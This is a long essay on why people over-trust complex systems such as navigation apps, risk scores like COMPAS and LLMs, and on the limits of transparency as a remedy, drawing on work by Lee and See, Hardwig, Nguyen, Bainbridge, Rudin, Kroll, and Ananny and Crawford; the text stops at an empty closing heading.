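# Over-trust in systems too complex to understand, and the limits of transparency as a remedy

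## What trust, reliance and transparency mean here

A driver in an unfamiliar town turns left because a navigation app shows a left turn. She has not seen the map data, does not know how the app estimates traffic, and could not repeat the route calculation even if she were shown it. People rely in the same way on credit scores, hospital software, accounting systems and chatbots, which no user, and often no engineer, understands as a whole. People keep using these systems because they mostly work, but problems arise when a system is wrong and people still follow it.

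Legislators, engineers and campaigners usually propose to remedy over-trust with transparency, which means making a system's workings, data or reasons available to someone outside it. They hope that a person who can see how a system works will know when to doubt it. Whether they are right is an empirical question, but it is hard to ask without first separating several things that people ordinarily call "trust".

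### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on studies of people working with automated machinery, gives the standard account. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. In Lee and See's words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". When people cannot inspect a system, trusting it means expecting it to do its job without checking it, and relying on it means acting on its output. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is at the task, and people may trust it more or less than that capability warrants.

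Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Over-trust lies above the diagonal, where a person expects more of the system than its reliability warrants, and distrust lies below it. In one case of over-trust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

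Matching trust to a system's average performance isn't enough, and Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a system about equally whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. Suppose the app is right nine times in ten and the driver trusts it to that degree. Her trust is calibrated on average, but she may still follow the app onto a road that flooded last night. To catch such errors, she needs trust that matches the app's reliability in the case at hand, which is a much more demanding standard.

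Lee and See divide the information that could bring trust into line with a system's capability into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Transparency mostly provides information about process. Someone who has driven with a navigation app for five years knows a good deal about its performance and nothing about its process, but she is not obviously worse placed to judge how far to trust it than someone who has read the source code and never driven with it.

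Trust tends to increase reliance, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option available. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who distrusted AI but used it constantly. They avoided asking their teaching assistants, whom they did trust, because they feared looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but turned to it when stuck at two in the morning; another admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should". The students were describing their own habits, and eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that people can rely heavily on a system they distrust.

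The difference between trust and reliance matters for any remedy that works by changing attitudes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information from large language models (LLMs, AI models that learn from text and answer in ordinary language), cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them. It also warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether rather than decide better when to use it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing how people use a system.

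Users' behaviour can show two kinds of failure. Over-reliance is following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. One possible source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information. Another is verification cost, the time and effort needed to check whether an output is right. For example, a driver using a navigation app could stop at every junction to check a paper map, but this would remove most of the app's benefit.

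### Opacity, and how much of it disclosure removes

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it works, so routing code that is opaque to a driver may be fairly clear to the engineer who wrote it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016).

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company or government agency withholds its code and data, perhaps to protect a commercial advantage, stop people gaming the system, or escape scrutiny. Another is lack of technical training, since most people can't read code. The last is scale. A model that has learned from millions of examples spreads each decision over more numbers than anyone can hold in mind, and the way it combines them need not resemble human reasoning. Burrell's point about scale applies even when the code is short and readable. A reader can understand every line of the program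 that trains a model and still be unable to follow what the model does once it operates on data.

Disclosure can, in principle, remove secrecy. It helps only indirectly when people lack the training to read code. An auditor or a journalist can read the published code for them, but they must then trust that person. Disclosure by itself doesn't help when the obstacle is the system's scale. Anyone can download all the numbers that make up some LLMs, but a user can't learn why the model gave a particular answer by reading through them.

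### Three things people mean by transparency

People who demand transparency may want an organisation to publish its code or data, to use an interpretable model (one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation), or to make the system explain each output to the person who receives it. Meeting one of these demands does not necessarily meet the others.

Publication deals with secrecy. An interpretable model deals with scale: if a bank scores loan applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments, a clerk with a pencil can redo the sum. (The bank can still keep the scorecard in a drawer, in which case a very simple model remains opaque to the applicant.) Explaining single outputs leaves the model as complicated as it was and adds an account of why it produced this result for this case. Schemmer and colleagues call such explanations local, as against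 global ones, which describe the model as a whole. Most experiments on whether transparency improves people's decisions test local explanations, and these take several forms:

- Feature weights attach a number to each input to show how far it pushed the output one way or the other, such as plus 3 for income and minus 5 for missed payments.
- Heat maps colour the parts of an image, or the words of a text, that counted most.
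- Similar examples show the user earlier cases that resemble the present one, together with their outcomes.
- Written rationales give reasons for the output in a few sentences of ordinary language.
- Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that an LLM produces before its answer.

The numbers behind feature weights and heat maps are estimates. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate them for text. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs similar to the case in question, then uses the simple model's weights. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, estimate how much a word contributes to the output when it is added to various combinations of the other words. All of these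 methods can give each word a score, but a list of single scores leaves out interactions between words. For example, if a fact-checking model reached its verdict by matching a name in the claim to the same name in the evidence, separate scores for the two words will not show the match.

Sun also distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them achieve their goals, and faithful if it reports what produced the output. A readable, persuasive explanation can have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Readers cannot detect this from the explanation alone, so researchers need technical tests of the model to establish faithfulness.

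### Counting reliance: a worked example

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it. Suppose an AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. A user follows 92 of its answers, including 76 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that the user follows, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Under-reliance, the share of right answers that the user rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Rejecting a wrong answer in a yes-or-no case means giving the right one, so the user is right in 76 plus 4 cases, a joint accuracy of 80%.

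Now the system adds an explanation to every answer, and the user follows 79 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| Agreement | 92% | 98% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 95% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% |

With the explanations, the user gained three cases by accepting more good advice and lost three by accepting more bad advice. The user agreed with the AI more often but judged its advice no better, so measuring only agreement would make the explanations look like a success. The AI alone also scores 80%, so the user adds nothing to accuracy in either column.

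*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general relation for yes-or-no decisions. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the user follows a right answer plus the share in which the user overrides a wrong one. The rate of agreement and the AI's accuracy therefore determine only a range for final accuracy. If an AI is right in 70% of cases and a user follows it in 70% of cases, their joint accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which cases the user follows. When a user follows the AI more often than it is right, the highest possible accuracy is 100% plus the AI's accuracy minus the rate of agreement. In the worked example, this maximum is 88% before the explanations and 82% after them. The explanations left accuracy unchanged but removed most of the room for improvement.

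The 16 cases behind an over-reliance figure of 80% may include mistakes the user would have made alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. Suppose that in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, the user in the example had already made the same mistake and kept her answer. In the other 10, she started with the right answer, then switched to the AI's wrong one in 6 cases and kept her own in 4. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses a measure called relative positive self-reliance, which would give her a score of 4 out of 10. Its counterpart, relative positive AI reliance, measures how often the user switches to the AI's answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. The paper also reports the switch fraction, the share of all initial disagreements in which the user moves to the AI's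 answer. Like agreement, it doesn't account for whether the AI was right.

A deeper objection is that judging reliance by how each case turned out can be unfair to the user. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone, and cannot tell which of a more accurate AI's answers are wrong, should sensibly follow every answer, yet would score 100% for over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a similar contradiction in published experiments. Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the people followed it too little, yet most of the loss came from wrong advice that they accepted, which the usual definition counts as following it too much. The researchers instead measure how often a user sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare this with how often an ideally rational person would do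 so given the same information. They separately count the loss from choosing the wrong cases in which to side with it. This seems right as a diagnosis of what went wrong in a person's reasoning. The case-by-case measure is still useful because it records what happened when the system erred, but a high score does not prove that the user was careless.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it for AI advice. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance, and 20 of the 22 used novices rather than experts in the task. Nearly all of this work assumes that advice is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible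 AI*, note that an LLM's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. A lawyer who asks an LLM for a ten-paragraph memo, keeps nine paragraphs and rewrites the tenth has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the advice, and whether she relied on it too much depends on the content of the paragraphs she kept.

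## Theory: why people rely on systems they cannot understand

People rely on systems they cannot follow largely because checking them takes more time and effort than they can spare. A lawyer who checked every line of an LLM's memo against the case law, for example, would save little time by asking for the memo. Sociologists and philosophers had worked out much of the reasoning behind this reliance long before chatbots existed, and most of it shows that such reliance is normal and often sensible. The claim that people trust these systems too much needs a further argument, which is easy to assume but harder to defend.

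### Acting where calculation gives out

In *Trust* (1968), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust reduces the complexity of the future. So many things could happen next that someone who tried to prepare for all of them would never get anything done. A person who trusts acts as if some of them will not happen, without having shown that they won't. Gathering more information helps only to a point, because each fact raises others to check, and eventually she has to act.

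The British sociologist Anthony Giddens applied a similar idea to modern institutions in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). He wrote about "expert systems", meaning organised bodies of technical knowledge such as aviation, medicine and banking (not the AI programs of the same name). The Society Pages' *Trust and Complex Technology* (2011), an essay that extends Giddens's idea to personal devices, uses the example of an airliner. No single engineer understands all of the aircraft's systems, and understanding them all might take more people than the plane can carry. Passengers therefore trust the institutions that organise and regulate the engineers' knowledge. For Giddens, this trust is more than an estimate of the odds of a crash, and expresses "a commitment to something rather than just a cognitive understanding".

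Giddens used the term "access points" for where lay people meet these systems, such as the cabin crew, the doctor's surgery and the bank counter. Passengers take comfort from a calm crew, although a calm crew is weak evidence about the engines. A navigation app's access point is its screen, where the map looks just as crisp when the road data is three years old. Access points can lead to over-trust because the evidence users get there is about the system's surface.

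### When it is rational to rely on what one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that the passenger is often being reasonable. The philosopher John Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, but he had no evidence of his own for either. In his account of this situation, person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has none but has good grounds for thinking that A does. Those grounds are evidence that A has done the work needed to find out, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig held that B's belief can be rational even if B has not done that work, could not do it, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, since each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

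He also argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts. Asking a second expert about the first does not avoid this dependence, because it only adds another person to depend on.

Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of high-energy light produced short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. They looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 that counted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. The theorists who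 would use the result could not have run the experiment, and neither they nor the experimenters could have built the machine.

Hardwig allowed exceptions that matter a good deal for software. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions count for more from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because the fellow expert can test the argument itself. When experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend judgement or choose on some basis that is not fully rational. Willard (1990) argued in *Authority* that deferring to experts is presumptively rational but also shuts down debate, a cost that Hardwig's argument leaves out. Willard still did not think the answer was to demand that individuals master complex fields for themselves.

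The whole argument also depends on Hardwig's condition that a sound chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. The physics case meets this condition, even if the evidence is spread over many people. But when a user asks an LLM whether two medicines interact, the engineers who built the model have no evidence about the medicines. At best, they have test results showing how often the model answers such questions correctly. That seems enough to justify some reliance, but the user is now relying on evidence of a success rate rather than evidence for this answer. As with the flooded road, the user cannot tell from a success rate whether this is one of the cases where the system is wrong.

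### Trust as ceasing to question

Hardwig asked what justifies deference, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes what a person who defers is doing. He defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. A trusting person tends to accept at once that the thing will work and to deflect questions about whether she should accept this. Trust saves some of our limited attention by settling certain matters in advance. An experienced climber, for example, doesn't think about the rope, so she can attend to the climb.

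Trust of this kind is different from a high estimate of reliability. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen still relied on other drivers and would have judged their goodwill the same as before, but could no longer stop worrying about them. Such trust can give way, but only to stronger reasons than those that would normally count against a belief. So a trusting user may notice a small oddity in a system's output and let it pass, even though it would have bothered her if she had been weighing the matter from scratch.

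People can also doubt something in general and still trust it in particular cases. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is and accepts that her own is unreliable too, yet never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast. A chatbot user could similarly agree that chatbots make mistakes and still act on the answer in front of her.

Nguyen's household keeps a shopping list in an online document. Whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking who added an item or whether it was a mistake. Skipping these checks makes the list efficient, but it also means that mistaken entries get bought too, and Nguyen insists that the efficiency and the vulnerability cannot be separated. Users of a large system rarely know what they are relying on. Google Search consists of components from thousands of researchers and institutions. Many of these components contain others,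 and engineers keep changing them. Users who came to trust last year's version carry that trust over to this year's without anyone asking them. Nguyen concludes that some people take up technology too eagerly, which he calls a new form of gullibility, but not that people should stop trusting it.

### What networks add

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine two properties, however careful the staff are. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack that each step sets off the next before anyone can step in. Staff on the spot need freedom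 to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control, and an organisation struggles to provide both.

Nguyen draws on Perrow to compare how loosely and tightly linked organisations pass information along. In a loosely linked organisation, each person interprets information before acting on it. In a tightly linked one, a program feeds a number straight into another program's calculations. By this comparison, a clerk who asks why a balance doubled overnight is a source of slack. If she learns to accept whatever the screen shows, she becomes another tight link, and errors pass through her as fast as through the software. Over-trust therefore misleads the user and also removes a check that could have caught the error.

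Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, thinks that much ordinary technology is now too complex for even experts to fully understand. In *Overcomplicated* (2016), he attributes this partly to accretion and interconnection. Systems accrete because engineers usually add to an old system instead of replacing it, since too much already depends on it. A bank may run a phone app on top of a website on top of a ledger program whose programmers have retired. Interconnection adds more ways for a system to fail. Ten components can form 45 pairs, a hundred can form 4,950, and faults may involve more than two components at a time. Someone may understand each component perfectly and still not know what a particular combination will do.

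The Daily Beast published an extract from the book as *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (2016). Arbesman's main example there is 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes because of a computer problem, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. People on Twitter suspected a cyberattack, but Arbesman thought the more likely cause was "a lot of buggy software that no one fully grasped".

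The example supports less than he concludes from it. United soon blamed a faulty router, and the exchange blamed a software update that it had begun to install the evening before. Engineers could therefore explain these faults afterwards, though they had not foreseen them. There is also no sign that one outage caused another, so the day is a poor example of failure spreading between organisations. Other exchanges went on trading the same shares, which is the kind of slack that Perrow found missing at Three Mile Island. Most importantly, everyone could see that something was broken, so the outages gave nobody a reason to over-trust the systems. A system that keeps running and produces plausible but wrong figures is a harder case.

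Arbesman also repeats a story from the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, who visited a particle accelerator in Strasbourg in 1977, asked whether anybody understood all of it, and found that nobody did. Arbesman says this should make people uncomfortable. Hardwig's physicists are a good reason to be less alarmed, since none of them understood their whole experiment either and they still got a sound measurement. Whether one person understands all of a system seems a bad test of whether it deserves trust, and it matters more whether somebody would notice an error.

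### Misjudged understanding and lost practice

People could protect themselves to some extent by noticing how little they understand. They turn out to be bad at this. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the problem its name, the illusion of explanatory depth, in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
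2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They tried to answer a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but Rozenblit and Keil repeated it in several variations. People consistently rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or film plots, so general overconfidence cannot explain the result.

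One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. She wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio behaves. Someone who uses an app daily can easily explain how to use it, and may therefore think they understand how it works.

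In three preregistered studies, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain one thing then claimed to know less about unrelated things as well. For instance, explaining a zip lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. This casts doubt on researchers' long-held assumption that explaining a zip lowers people's ratings of their knowledge of zips by exposing gaps in it. The exercise seems to make people more modest in general rather than better informed about one device.

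How much the illusion contributes to over-trust is an open question. The participants overrated their own understanding, which is not the same as overrating the device. Zips work well, so a person who wrongly believes she can explain one comes to no harm by relying on it. The illusion becomes dangerous when people use their supposed understanding to decide when a system needs checking. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may strengthen the illusion, because people mistake what they can easily look up for what they know. This is plausible, but still a forecast. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, is more hopeful. He accepts that lay people have a coarse understanding full of gaps, and that they overrate it, but points out that scientists may not be so different, and that science works anyway because they learn to draw on what other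 people understand.

Organisations often keep a trained person in charge of an automated system because professionals should supervise it better than lay users. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can fail in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill they need in an emergency, and people are bad at watching a screen on which nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

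Bainbridge noted that when a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time whether its decisions are correct, only whether they look acceptable. The operators she described could at least remember running the plant themselves, but a junior accountant who has only ever used the software never learned to do the work without it.

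### Does opacity lead to too much trust, or too little?

Someone who can't check a system may refuse to use it, or use it while distrusting it, as the computer science students did who turned to AI at two in the morning. She may also trust it about as far as its record warrants, or further. Luhmann, Hardwig and Nguyen explain why refusing means giving up a lot and why constant wariness is tiring, but not whether her trust will match the system's record or exceed it. Opacity alone does not guarantee over-trust, which also requires that something raise her expectations and nothing correct them. This could happen because of a polished screen, a false sense of understanding, or a long run of right answers followed by an unannounced change. Whether any of these is present depends on the system and its setting.

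The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, thinks that opacity works in the opposite direction. In his view, trusting someone requires good reason to believe that they are competent and that they will act on one's behalf. He imagines a broker who earns a client a good return by investing in coal, despite knowing that the client is committed to fighting climate change. The broker is competent but has betrayed the client. How and why someone does a job therefore matter as well as the result, and a deep learning system (one that finds its own patterns in data through many layers of calculation) hides both. People might have grounds to rely on such a system, but not to trust it. Von Eschenbach cites a 2020 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which fewer than half of respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and three other countries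 said they trusted AI, even as its use was growing.

This is mainly an argument about what would justify trust, and people often trust without justification. The survey does cover people's actual attitudes, but towards AI as a category. As Nguyen's memory researcher illustrates, a person can doubt a category and still accept each particular output without question. Respondents may also have been thinking of their jobs, or of the companies involved, rather than of opacity. In *Philosophy & Technology*, Thomas J. Mitchell disputes the argument itself and holds that opacity alone should not rule out trusting AI. Von Eschenbach ends up closer to Hardwig than his starting point suggests. He allows that a patient can trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands something of how the software reaches its results. On this view, the patient trusts the whole arrangement of people and machines.

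These writers' views imply different predictions about what people will do when a system becomes harder to check but stays just as accurate, although none of the writers presented their views as forecasts.

| View | Expected effect | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | People question the system less, and a run of right answers makes them question it less still | Over-reliance |
| Von Eschenbach | People trust the system less, because they cannot see how or why it reaches its results | Under-reliance |
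| Arbesman | Some people fear the system and others revere it | Both, in different people |
| Bainbridge | Supervisors lose the ability to judge the system, the more so the longer it runs well | Over-reliance that grows with time |

Nguyen and von Eschenbach could both be right about the same person, who might give an opaque system a low score on a questionnaire and still follow its advice. An experiment that measured only her attitude or only her behaviour would wrongly appear to settle the matter. Arbesman's view poses another problem for researchers, because a group made up of worshippers and refusers can have a moderate average level of trust. An hour-long laboratory session is also too short to test Bainbridge's account, in which operators lose their skills over months or years.

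### Reasonable and misplaced dependence

If opacity does not settle whether a person trusts too much, the difference must lie in what surrounds the system. Compare the driver with the manager of a small shop whose accounting software reports that £2,000 is missing. Neither understands the program she depends on. But when the app is wrong the road ends in a field, and the driver finds out within minutes. She can turn round, and thousands of other drivers will report the same error. The manager has only the software's own records to set against the software's figure. If the supplier would have to pay for admitting a fault, its assurance that the program works falls under Hardwig's exception for experts with a stake in the answer. (Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, put branch managers in much this position.)

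Depending on a system is reasonable when its errors tend to be discovered, when the people who vouch for it have evidence and no strong motive to hide its faults, and when someone has time to act before an error causes harm. Users can often find out something about these conditions without learning how the system works. The conditions also vary between uses of the same system. Anyone who reads an LLM's draft of a birthday speech can see its faults, but a court citation from the same model may look perfect even though the case doesn't exist.

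Someone still has to do the checking that everyone else relies on. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends the Enlightenment ideal of judging the evidence for oneself, but only for people who serve as experts in a field. This fits Hardwig's condition that the chain of trust must end in evidence. If the shop manager trusts the auditor, the auditor trusts the supplier, and the supplier is confident because no auditor has ever complained, each is deferring sensibly but nobody has looked at the accounts.

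Reasonable dependence can still end badly. Hardwig conceded that a person may have good reasons to believe an expert who turns out to be wrong. A user's dependence becomes misplaced when she keeps relying on a system even though the conditions that made this reasonable no longer hold, for instance because the supplier has replaced the model or stopped investigating complaints. If she has no way of knowing this, the fault lies mainly with whoever could have told her.

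## Theory: the arguments for and against transparency

The simplest argument for transparency is that users should be told about changes and problems that affect whether they can rely on a system. If the supplier of an accounts program has to announce that it has replaced its model, or publish the complaints it receives, a shop manager can learn that her reasons for relying on the program no longer hold, even if she doesn't understand how it works. Most objections to transparency address a more ambitious hope, that people who can see how a system works will know when to doubt it.

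### What disclosure makes possible

American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the completed forms will contain a mistake (about 73%, if the mistakes are independent). Such mistakes have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. A defendant who can read the form may notice a specific error, such as an arrest that never happened, and contest it, which is much harder for someone who sees only the score.

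Disclosure can also show what a system leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and they could learn it from a single sentence on the score sheet.

Openness may also deter abuse. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) traces this hope to the eighteenth century, when Sweden gave publishers a right to see government records and Jeremy Bentham argued that people behave better the more strictly others watch them. A lender that must publish its scoring factors has a reason to drop any it could not defend in public.

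Most people will never read a scoring formula, but they can benefit when someone else examines the system. The news organisation ProPublica reviewed COMPAS scores and found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, points out that this gap follows mathematically when the two groups have different arrest rates and a given score must mean the same risk for everyone. The review still exposed a fairness problem that earlier observers had missed and that no defendant could have found from her own score.

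### Interpretable models instead of added explanations

ProPublica also fitted a simple statistical model to the COMPAS scores. Race helped predict the scores in that model, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks this was a mistake. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores of a program that doesn't. ProPublica's finding about error rates holds regardless of how COMPAS works, but its accusation about race was a guess that anyone could have checked if the company had published the formula.

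Rudin concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it, so if the original is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even when the outputs match, the explanation may reach them differently, as ProPublica's model may have done.

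Some explanations also leave out important information. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that the image shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute, and they look almost the same. A heat map shows which parts of an image the model used, which is little help to someone who wants to know how the model used them.

Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" seems too strong. Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses everyone with more than five missed payments, whatever else is on the form. If the bank tells this to an applicant with seven missed payments, she has a true explanation of her refusal that is far simpler than the model. An explanation of one decision has to be right about that decision but need not reproduce the rest of the model. Rudin's argument does show that a simplified account of a whole model will be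 wrong somewhere, and that users need some way to find out where.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct false assumptions about the data. For predicting rearrest, she reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS. Companies have little reason to sell such rules, however, because a customer who has seen them doesn't need to pay for each prediction.

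This argument is persuasive for risk scores. Rudin, who had worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. Her experience can't rule out exceptions, and it predates the general use of LLMs. Nobody has built a model that can draft a legal memo and whose calculations a clerk could work through by hand. A court could still use an LLM to summarise a defendant's file and a short list of rules to calculate the risk, so that people could at least inspect the final calculation.

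### Unknowability as an excuse

Kroll argues that a computer system is a product that somebody built for a purpose and judged fit for that purpose. Outsiders can ask for the grounds of that judgement even if they can't follow the system's calculations, and Kroll calls it malpractice for an organisation to have none. The argument answers a claim sometimes made by people who deploy opaque systems, that nobody can know why the system did what it did. Aircraft makers give firm guarantees of safety even though aircraft are complex too.

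He describes two ways to understand such a system. One is to examine its design, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. The other is to study its behaviour, which auditors can do by comparing its inputs, outputs and real-world results. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed applicants tend to repay. Clothes may correlate with income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could buy a suit to improve their score. Reviewers should reject that model, and can do so without tracing its calculations.

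Kroll also objects to treating software's harms as a kind of pollution, an unforeseeable side effect, because he thinks this excuses failures in advance. But he doubts the standard remedies too. He argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, and that explaining each decision to the person it affects won't reveal that the system treats one group worse than another. He would rather organisations disclosed the assumptions and tests behind a system.

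Kroll's argument seems right about responsibility, because deploying a system one doesn't understand is a choice. It is less convincing as a claim that every system can be understood. It relies on someone having judged each system fit for a purpose, but people use a general chatbot for birthday speeches, contracts and questions about medicines, and its developer can't have tested it for every use. Kroll could reply that selling the chatbot for all those uses is itself a decision the company must defend. Even if the company is to blame for a wrong answer, the person asking about medicines still doesn't know whether to believe what the chatbot says.

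### Ten limits of the ideal

According to Ananny and Crawford, most calls for transparency rest on the hope that seeing a system produces knowledge of it, and that this knowledge makes it possible to govern the system. They list ten reasons why this hope may fail. Some concern poor disclosure by organisations, but others would remain even if disclosure were complete, honest, up to date and well organised.

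| Limit | How it arises | A possible reply | Remains if disclosure is perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Data brokers carry on despite exposure | Give a regulator the power to act | Yes |
| Harm | Publication exposes vulnerable people or helps others game the system | Give access to auditors only | Yes |
| Concealment by volume | An organisation buries one damaging page in reams of paper | Require records that people can search | No |
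| False choices | People argue as if total openness and total secrecy were the only options | Specify who should see what | No |
| Burden on individuals | Each person has to find, read and judge the information | Let experts check for them | Yes |
| Trust | Openness may not make people more trusting | Aim for calibrated trust | Yes |
| Professional boundaries | Experts make a show of openness while guarding what they know | Bring in independent experts | No |
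| Seeing without understanding | Observers see the parts but not how they behave together | Let observers experiment | Yes |
| Technical limits | Engineers with full access can't say where an image recogniser goes wrong | Test its outputs, or don't deploy it | Yes |
| Time | The system changes after the disclosure | Keep old versions and a log of changes | No |

Ananny and Crawford think that looking inside a system is often the wrong way to learn about it. A scoring program's effects depend on who enters the data, what officials do with the score, and which other programs receive it. They draw on educators who had children build and alter small systems, because children learn more about how patterns arise by changing the pieces than by looking at them. Similarly, someone who asks a navigation app for the same route at six different times of day may learn more about it than someone who reads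 its code. This is a good objection to only publishing code, but hardly one to transparency in general, since letting outsiders experiment on a system also makes its workings available.

They report that little substantial research confirms the common belief that openness makes people trust an organisation more. People's responses vary with what the organisation discloses, when, and how clearly. But this counts against transparency only if the aim is to raise trust. When people already trust a system too much, a disclosure that lowers their trust is useful.

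### Disclosure done badly

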